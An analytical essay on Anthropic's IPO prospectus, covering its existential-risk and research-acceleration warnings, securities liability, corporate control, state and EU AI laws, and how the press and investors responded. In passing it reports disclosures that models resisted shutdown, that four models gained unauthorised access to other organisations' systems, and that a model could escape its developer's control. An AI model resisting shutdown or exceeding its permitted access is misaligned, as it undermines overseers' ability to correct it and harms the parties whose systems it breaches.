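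Ervine noted in February that the heads of the AI companies had all speculated in public about disaster. She thought a prospectus would look strange if it promised that AI could transform the world for the better but didn't mention that AI could also end it. She was discussing appearances, but the law is also relevant, because Section 11 requires a company to include any facts needed to keep its other statements from misleading. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's founders told investors in their letter that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. It would be hard for the company to include that statement and leave the worst dangers out of its risk factors.

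Public warnings can also serve as evidence of what a company knew. Dario Amodei's September essay had already described AI starting to speed up its own development at Anthropic. If the prospectus had described acceleration only as a possibility, and the shares had later collapsed because a model got out of control, the investors' lawyers would have compared the two documents and asked why the chief executive had disclosed less to people buying the shares than to readers of his essay.

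Leaving out the warning would have been risky, though there is a reasonable argument for doing so. Investors can't be misled about something they already know, so a company might omit a danger that its chief executive had discussed on every news channel. Anthropic could have argued that the existential risk was already part of the "total mix" of information. But under Section 11, the defendant must prove that a buyer knew the missing fact when buying, which would be difficult with a very large number of buyers.

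The argument is also much weaker for the threshold. Everyone could read Amodei's essays, but only Anthropic and a few outsiders such as METR had seen the internal estimates. METR was about to publish a report, so if the prospectus had not mentioned the speed-up on 5 November, investors would have learned of it from a nonprofit's website rather than from the company selling them shares. Anthropic knew the report was coming, so the publication date plausibly affected the timing of the amendment, though no source confirms this.

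### Whether liability makes the warning more believable

The State of AI argues that the prospectus should count for more than Anthropic's earlier statements about existential risk. It says those statements had unusually little downside for the company and even helped it by setting it apart as the careful AI laboratory. In a risk factor, by contrast, the company addresses people who are deciding whether to invest, and it does so under threat of liability.

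Lawyers, directors and underwriters all had their own reasons to challenge statements they could not support, so the warning faced a much stricter review than an executive's essay would. But the threat of liability discourages omitting a risk far more than exaggerating one. A company that leaves out a risk can lose a great deal if the risk comes true, while a company that exaggerates one loses almost nothing in court, because investors rarely lose money when a feared disaster fails to happen. The safest approach is therefore to list every risk. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* tells companies that well-drafted risk factors play a "crucial role" in defending them against fraud claims.

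SEC Chair Paul Atkins has made the same complaint. In a February speech described in Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), he recalled that regulators expected two or three pages when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005. The section has since become one of the longest in those reports, which Atkins blamed on fear of lawsuits. Prospectuses have grown too. According to a chart published with Mills's article, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Facebook, now Meta, when it went public. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read. Mowshowitz, one of the few people to read the October prospectus closely, called such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he made an exception for the parts that matter.

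A warning is informative only if a company is less likely to give it when the risk is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some danger is serious. If companies mention such a danger 95 percent of the time when it is serious and 80 percent of the time when it is not, reading about it should raise the investor's estimate only to about 54 percent. Now suppose companies make an embarrassing admission 60 percent of the time when it is true and 2 percent of the time when it is false. Reading that admission should raise an estimate of 50 percent to about 97 percent.

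Anthropic's statements range between these two cases.

| Statement | What Anthropic risked by exaggerating | What liability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Others have raised concerns about existential risk | Almost nothing in court | Little |
| Anthropic has missed an acceleration in the past | Embarrassment, for no obvious gain | A lot |
| It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Some risk, if the estimates did not support it | Some |
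| It has decided that it has met the threshold | A claim that it misled buyers about its prospects | A lot about whether it made the decision, less about whether the decision was right |

The two statements about the threshold are more believable than ordinary risk factors because exaggeration could expose Anthropic to lawsuits and fines. An investor might buy shares because Anthropic's research seemed about to speed up. If the price then fell and the company had no good grounds for its statements, that investor would have a plausible claim. The SEC has also acted against companies that overstate their use of AI, fining two investment firms a total of $400,000 in 2024. The same principle would apply to Anthropic, though a fine of that size would be trivial for it.

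Liability can at best make a company report its beliefs and evidence honestly. It can't make a forecast accurate, so readers must still judge how well the company can predict its own progress.

Securities law also does little to make companies explain themselves. In September, Semafor published joke risk factors for AI companies. In one, the company "continues to assess the likelihood of the end of the world". Two months later, Anthropic told investors, "We continue to assess the underlying data." That statement is safe to make because nobody could prove it false or learn much from it.

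Other AI companies will probably borrow from the document. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats it as a precedent for later listings, and OpenAI's lawyers can now use it as a model. If every AI company copies the sentence about existential risk, investors will soon skip it, as they skip the warning that key employees may leave. The admission about missing an acceleration is harder to copy, because a company would first have to discover that it had missed one.

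## What the warning obliges Anthropic to do

Securities law required Anthropic to describe the danger accurately to the people buying its shares, but it did not require the company to act on that danger. A company can warn that its safeguards may fall behind and then carry on as before, as long as the warning stays true. Any duty to act would come from Anthropic's own safety policy, its legal form, the people who control its board or the laws on AI.

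### A safety policy that Anthropic can revise

The RSP is the only one of these that mentions the acceleration threshold. If Anthropic crosses it, the company has to do more research, logging and reporting, but in most circumstances it does not have to stop. Many of Anthropic's plans are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments", as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February rewrite.

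Nobody outside Anthropic has a contractual right to enforce the policy, and Anthropic can change it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The policy does include some checks. According to Williams and Freund, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, many of them can read the unredacted Risk Reports, and an outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

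Another check applies if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger its competitors already pose. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. This rule could matter soon, because much of Anthropic's case for not slowing down is about its competitors. But Anthropic decides what argument to make, and it could avoid the rule by arguing that its models are safe enough in themselves.

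### Public benefit law and who can sue

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where public benefit law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. The law does not rank the three, so a director could cite it to support an expensive pause, or to support continuing because a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead.

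Delaware courts would probably accept either decision. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

Only stockholders can sue over this duty. In a listed company they need to own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough, which is easy for a fund and possible for a group of small investors. People who could be harmed by AI but own no stock cannot sue under this law, even though the directors are supposed to consider their interests.

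Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Anthropic (2026) has promised to publish such a report every year, and the first one ends with commentary from the trust.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only Class A was for sale in the offering.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
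|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
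| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust is more unusual than its dual-class stock. Founders often keep control when a technology company goes public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

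*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1 percent. If no majority agrees, that share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg adds that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder can also name a ranked list of successors and keep it confidential. Investors therefore may not know who could inherit a say over the company.

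The founders' share elects only the directors that the trust does not. The prospectus says that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members, but that count includes empty seats, so the trust can still lack a majority of sitting directors. Before the listing, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of those four had been vacant since May. That left three trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

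*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description is fair, because the four could question management's reasoning but would need technical advice to judge whether a model was safe.

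Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock. The exact conditions are probably in the trust and founder agreements, which Anthropic published as exhibits to its October filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists these agreements among the 33 exhibits and reports that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

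If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need their staff's support to override the trust. They might struggle to get it in a dispute about safety, since more than 500 Anthropic employees signed the July letter asking for the means to slow AI development. But employees also own shares, which could lose value during a long pause.

Investors used to have a similar power. Before the listing, a supermajority of them could terminate the arrangement, according to a paper described by Fortune (2026).

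Some of the board's arrangements are less independent than those of a typical listed company. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both directors chosen by the trust.

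### What AI safety laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the US law most relevant to the warning. It applies to developers that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As enacted, it requires them to:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days with the reasons for it
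- cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

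The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Faster AI research alone does not meet this definition, but a model that escaped control because safeguards had not kept pace could.

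Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable at the time. Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

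SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the RSP, to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic could therefore break a promise that appears only in the RSP without necessarily violating SB 53's requirement, though it could still be liable if it had misled people about what it was doing.

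New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. As amended in early 2026, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Anthropic has signed the accompanying code of practice, which lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities a developer should consider. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of roughly $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2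 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so displacing SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Coverage of Anthropic's listing mentions neither, but few of those reports were about state law, so this is only weak evidence that the state laws still stood in December 2026.

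### If a model crosses the threshold in January

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on what it expected of future models. The table shows whom it would have to tell if it concluded in January 2027 that one of its existing models had crossed the threshold, assuming that the state and EU rules still apply as described.

| Who | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A Risk Report under the RSP, with redactions | Every three to six months, so by about February |
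| The board and the trust | The same report for approval, if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on comparison with competitors | No fixed date |
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The next quarterly summary, or Anthropic's own schedule |
| The EU's AI Office | An updated risk assessment, if the finding undermines the one for a model on sale in the EU | When Anthropic has reason to think so |
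| Investors | An updated risk factor, if the change is material | The annual report, due by the end of March |

None of these rules clearly requires Anthropic to make an announcement on the day it finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Crossing one is not on the SEC's list of events that a listed company must report within four business days, and it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless something else has gone wrong. California's summaries are also confidential. The public might therefore wait weeks to find out. Anthropic could announce the finding sooner, and until the finding was public it would have to be careful about selling shares.

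Dario Amodei could stop further development immediately, as he did when he postponed the training of the next model. The board could also order him to stop. If the directors refused, the trust could replace those it had elected with others who would vote for a pause. The founders and employees might then try to overrule the trust, so the dispute could last much longer than a 14-day waiting period.

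Public shareholders could not force a pause, because the founders can outvote them on general matters. California and New York could seek penalties for a missing report or a false statement, but neither state's law lets officials halt training. The European Commission could keep the model off the European market, but Anthropic could still use it for research in San Francisco and so speed up development of the next model.

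### Whether the warnings bind anyone

A critic could reasonably say that the warnings bind no one. Anthropic wrote the safety policy, can rewrite it, and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The people who can order a halt are all executives, directors or trustees in a structure the company created. The state laws mostly require paperwork, and their fines are too small to matter. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to the new policy, still say that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

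The best reply is that the warnings make it much harder for the directors to claim ignorance. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company's most central dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people, because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Anthropic's directors signed a document describing models that resist shutdown and research that may advance faster than its safeguards. If they ignored signs of these problems and a disaster followed, stockholders suing them would cite the prospectus as evidence that the directors knew of the risks.

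This duty also applies to ordinary companies, and unlike a claim for a misleading prospectus, it does not depend on what buyers knew. But directors can satisfy it by setting up a committee, reading its reports and responding to them in good faith. A board that considers all the evidence carefully and decides to continue has probably met this duty, even if the decision turns out to be terrible. The critic is therefore right that no one has to stop, but the directors must keep monitoring the risk.

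Anthropic could bind itself further without giving up its freedom to compete. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. To address the danger in the November warning, the approval rule would also need to cover internal use, so that the board votes before a new model starts helping to build the next one.

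## How the press, commentators and investors responded

People were arguing about Anthropic's prospectus more than four months before they could read it. Once Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, commentators knew that a list of risk factors was coming, and some said in advance what they would look for in it.

### Expectations before the filing

On 10 June, the financial news site TheStreet proposed a test of whether Anthropic's warning was sincere, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement*. Six days earlier, in the report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic had asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The writer noted that Anthropic had also used the word "option" on 1 June, when it said its draft filing gave it the "option to go public". The writer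 argued that the warning "was real" if the language about slowing down got past the lawyers and bankers and into the risk factors, and that its absence would show readers what the June report had been for.

Anthropic's filing only partly passes this test. Its risk factors discuss the danger at length, and in November Anthropic added that it was considering policy changes to keep humans in control of its model development. But press accounts of the prospectus quote nothing about a pause. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report on the September draft, quotes a passage that is closer to a reason for not slowing down, in which Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

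Securities law also gives lawyers good reasons to keep a frightening warning, which weakens a test that depends on their wanting to remove it. A passage about slowing down would have been more informative, because slowing down is something Anthropic might choose to do at its shareholders' expense.

Leo Fan, founder of the computing startup Cysic, was more suspicious. He told TheStreet that Anthropic was asking for options rather than restraint, and that a pause only a few laboratories could carry out would start to look like a way of keeping competitors out. He advised investors to "price the disclosure, not the press release". *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings within the same fortnight.

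### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The debate became much louder on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The post had over 115 million views by the next day and over 150 million by the day after.

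Coxon's claim was narrower than many summaries of it. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it was fake.

Coxon also expected people to suspect a publicity campaign. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger was replying to this post when he said that AI could kill all humans, and he began by agreeing with Coxon.

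Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before the listing. He gave up a stake that a higher valuation would have made more valuable, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere.

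Some writers disliked the whole exchange. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was sure that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That forecast was wrong, which is a fair reason to be wary of insiders' timelines, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about where AI is heading.

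Two days after the resignation, Semafor wondered how the lawyers would handle the end of civilisation and published its own joke risk factors. Several turned out to be quite close to the real document.

| Semafor's joke in September | What Anthropic told investors in October |
|---|---|
| The products might cause the collapse of civilisation | Advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks |
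| "Key man risk: We have one and he is not popular" | Dario Amodei's reputation could affect the business |
| Employees who post freely could bring political scrutiny | Statements by executives have attracted criticism from influential politicians |
| "We're the ones doing the hacking" | Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| No employee understands how the products work | Anthropic could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude |

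One of Semafor's jokes has no counterpart in the passages that reporters quoted. Semafor's imaginary managers call the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". Anthropic described both the danger and the mission, but in those passages it did not say how much danger the mission would justify.

### Two waves of coverage, and an early leak

Coverage of the existential risk language began on 29 September, when Reuters reported on the draft it had seen. Reuters called the language an extraordinary warning from a company seeking to profit from the same technology. It also reported some less dramatic statements that later reports mostly ignored. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The company did not say how much it spent on safety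 research. Earlier that month, it had estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing, based on one week in July.

The main wave of October coverage followed the public filing on the 26th. Mills called the filing's warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Nolan used nearly the same phrase a few hours later, but wrote that the warnings were not really a surprise from a company that had always been vocal about the dangers. CBS News quoted an expert who said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." Bloomberg took the range of risks as a hint of how hard it would be for ordinary investors to weigh the technology's promise against its peril.

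Some coverage led with subjects other than the risk to humanity. 虎嗅网 listed five main points for its Chinese readers and put safety last, after revenue, profit, customers and spending on compute. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) focused on political risk. Anthropic had warned that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company said it expected to continue its political advocacy. It did not name President Trump, who in September had mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel".

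The amendment of 2 November contained both the threshold warning and the third-quarter accounts, and reports differed in which they put first. Much of the English-language coverage was about the accounts. Rijo quoted the warning in his second paragraph but put the operating loss in the headline, and the Associated Press and Fortune also led with the finances. The Chinese sites IT之家 and DoNews led with the warning, as did Hunt, who was retelling a TechCrunch story.

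Three days later METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and coverage shifted from the company's expectations to this outside measurement. In their Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani explained that outside measurement mattered because most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks came from the AI companies, which the Trump administration had encouraged to police themselves. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, ran the story on 6 November.

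METR's assessment is better evidence about Anthropic's pace than the sentence in the amendment, so the press was right to give it attention. But a reader who saw only that coverage might have thought METR had confirmed the amendment's claim, although the two used different baselines.

### Comparing the headlines with the text

Most headlines had some basis in the documents. The errors were usually about whose AI Anthropic meant or what would happen if the threshold were met.

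| Headline or subheading | What the document says | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, 26 October: the risk factors include "human extinction" | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Fairly well, though existential risk also covers futures in which people survive |
| ABC News, 27 October: Anthropic says "its products" could pose an existential risk | Concerns about sufficiently advanced AI in general, if developers lack proper safeguards | Poorly |
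| IT之家, 3 November: recursive self-improvement is "close at hand" (translated) | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress | Poorly |
| DoNews, 3 November: Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly speeding up research (translated) | The same | Well, though "significantly" is weaker than "dramatically" |
| Chan and Huamani, 5 November: Anthropic is "rapidly accelerating AI development" | METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks | Well |

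ABC News quoted the full sentence about existential risk further down in the article, so readers who got that far could see the error in the subheading. The subheading also presented a concern as Anthropic's own claim, though the company had attributed it to people both inside and outside Anthropic.

IT之家's headline is the more serious mistake because it suggested that AI was now building itself. Anthropic could meet its definition while people still directed the research, and without having a model that could build its successor alone. The headline was therefore still wrong on 10 November, when Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. A headline saying only that Anthropic had met its threshold would have been premature on 3 November but fair a week later.

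Some of the November coverage also presented wording from the original filing as new. IT之家 and Hunt both reported the warning about safeguards falling behind as part of the amendment. But Mills had already quoted its key words on 26 October, when he wrote that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards.

A smaller problem with Rijo's article is its plain-language summary, where he writes that Claude may soon speed up research enough "to trigger extra safety rules". This suggests that crossing the threshold brings new rules into effect, when it mostly adds urgency to work that Anthropic had already planned.

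### Candour, marketing, legal caution or understatement

Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become increasingly hard to control. Much in the text supports this. ABC News quotes Anthropic as admitting that its safeguards are incomplete, and that people have already got around them and may do so again. The prospectus also discloses that models broke into other organisations' systems. A company that only wanted to sound thoughtful about the future would not need to disclose this much.

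One interpretation is that warnings about AI's power serve as advertising for the product. TheStreet's writer held a mild version, calling the June report and the listing "less a contradiction than a strategy". On this view, a company can believe in the danger and also see that a pause would favour whoever defines a responsible pause. Critics who hold a stronger version can point to the 6 percent of research computing that went to safety, and to Anthropic's release of a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. The 6 percent is only a rough guide, because it covers a single week and some safety work needs people more than chips. The release is stronger evidence, although Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models.

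Anthropic's political troubles count against the strong version of the claim, that the company issues its warnings only for commercial benefit. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to heavier regulation than similar rivals face. A company that only wanted to profit from sounding careful would probably have softened its message once the president started mocking its chief executive. But much of the conflict with Washington is about military uses of Claude, not extinction, so the warnings may have hurt the company less than its political troubles suggest.

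Marketing also explains some sentences, such as "Our models are speeding up our research," much better than others, such as "We did not notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards," which probably couldn't help sell shares.

Legal caution is a more ordinary explanation for the warning. Securities law gives companies a reason to list many risks, and Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common in IPOs. That explains why the prospectus includes a warning, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

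Coxon's comments in September suggest the opposite. If executives sound calmer in public than in private, a document that lawyers have edited should sound calmer still, and readers should assume that its writers are more worried than they appear. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the text itself. Hubinger's reply to Coxon supports them both, because he described the risk far more bluntly than the quoted risk factors do. But it supports them only partly, because Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, and a company of several thousand people does not have a single private opinion that its prospectus could understate.

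These readings are more compatible than their holders suggest. The lawyers could have insisted on a warning that the founders sincerely believed, and the founders could have welcomed the attention. I give most weight to the candour reading for the incidents and the missed acceleration, and to the understatement reading for extinction, where what senior staff say clearly differs from what the company told investors.

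### What investors paid

Investors bought the shares eagerly. On 10 November Anthropic set an estimated price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares, and it kept that range in the amendment of 17 November. On 18 November the company and the selling stockholders sold 980 million shares at $83, raising about $81 billion. That was a third more than the roughly $61 billion they would have raised by selling 825 million shares at the middle of the range.

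The underwriters then used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that this brought the total to about $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion. Seven companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they had reasons to invest besides the merits of the shares.

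Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported strong demand and said Anthropic had reserved up to 20 percent of the shares for retail investors, or individuals buying for themselves. The sale overtook SpaceX's as the largest IPO ever.

| Date | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
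| 3 December, close | about $82.79 | just below |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | 11% above |

The company was worth more than $2 trillion at the first trade, according to Constantin. Buyers at that price had lost about 13 percent by the end of the day. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, so any gain was notable. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could also sell 10 percent of their shares from the first day. Their sales may have held the price down.

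Dina also reported that the investment bank Needham began covering the shares with a buy recommendation and a $150 price target. Needham was not one of the 22 underwriters selling the offering.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives the December closing price and reports that the shares rose 10.98 percent on Friday 4 December. The previous day's price is calculated from that percentage. The shares lost about 15 percent between the first day's close and 3 December, then recovered most of the loss the next day. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run on 30 November, in the middle of this period. These prices do not establish whether the delay caused the fall, because they do not show on which days the shares fell, and a stock that can move 11 percent in a day can drop 15 percent in two weeks without a particular reason.

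### Why the price does not show that investors dismissed the warning

Investors may have dismissed the warning of catastrophe, but a high price does not show that they did, because it could have been much the same if they had taken the warning seriously.

The main reason is that the warning contained both good and bad news for shareholders. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's products may improve faster. Jialiang Chang, a director of security engineering at the blockchain security company CertiK, suggested in June that investors value Anthropic by modelling separate cases, including a pause and a forced stop. The table applies that method with invented numbers.

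| Case | Chance before the warning | Value per share before | Chance after the warning | Value per share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 80% | $100 | 70% | $115 |
| Pause | 15% | $60 | 20% | $60 |
| Forced stop | 5% | $20 | 10% | $20 |
| **Expected value** | | **$90** | | **$94.50** |

This investor now thinks a forced stop is twice as likely as before, and a pause is also more likely. But faster research makes the shares worth more if nothing interrupts it, so the investor will pay $4.50 more than before. Someone who saw only the price would think the warning was good news or contained nothing new.

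The price is a nearly useless measure of how likely investors think extinction is, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

There is also no IPO price from before the warning to compare with. The existential risk language had been public since September, and the threshold forecast came out on the same day as the third-quarter results. Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold in the same amendment that first gave a price range. The nearest earlier figure is the private valuation of $965 billion from May. The offer price implies a value of roughly $1.5 trillion, over 50 percent more, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters alone, so nobody can separate the effect of a few sentences in the risk factors from the effect of that growth.

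Finally, the investors who wanted to buy set the price. Based on the $2 trillion valuation at the first trade, the offering was only about 6 percent of the company. Investors alarmed by the warning could stay away, and an offering that small can do very well without them. They could also bet against the shares, but that is often difficult and expensive just after a listing.

The warning did not scare off enough buyers to make Anthropic cut the price or sell fewer shares, even though the text investors had during the roadshow said that the company had already met its threshold. Now that the shares trade daily, the market's reaction to the next such disclosure will be easier to observe, especially if Anthropic publishes it separately from its quarterly results.
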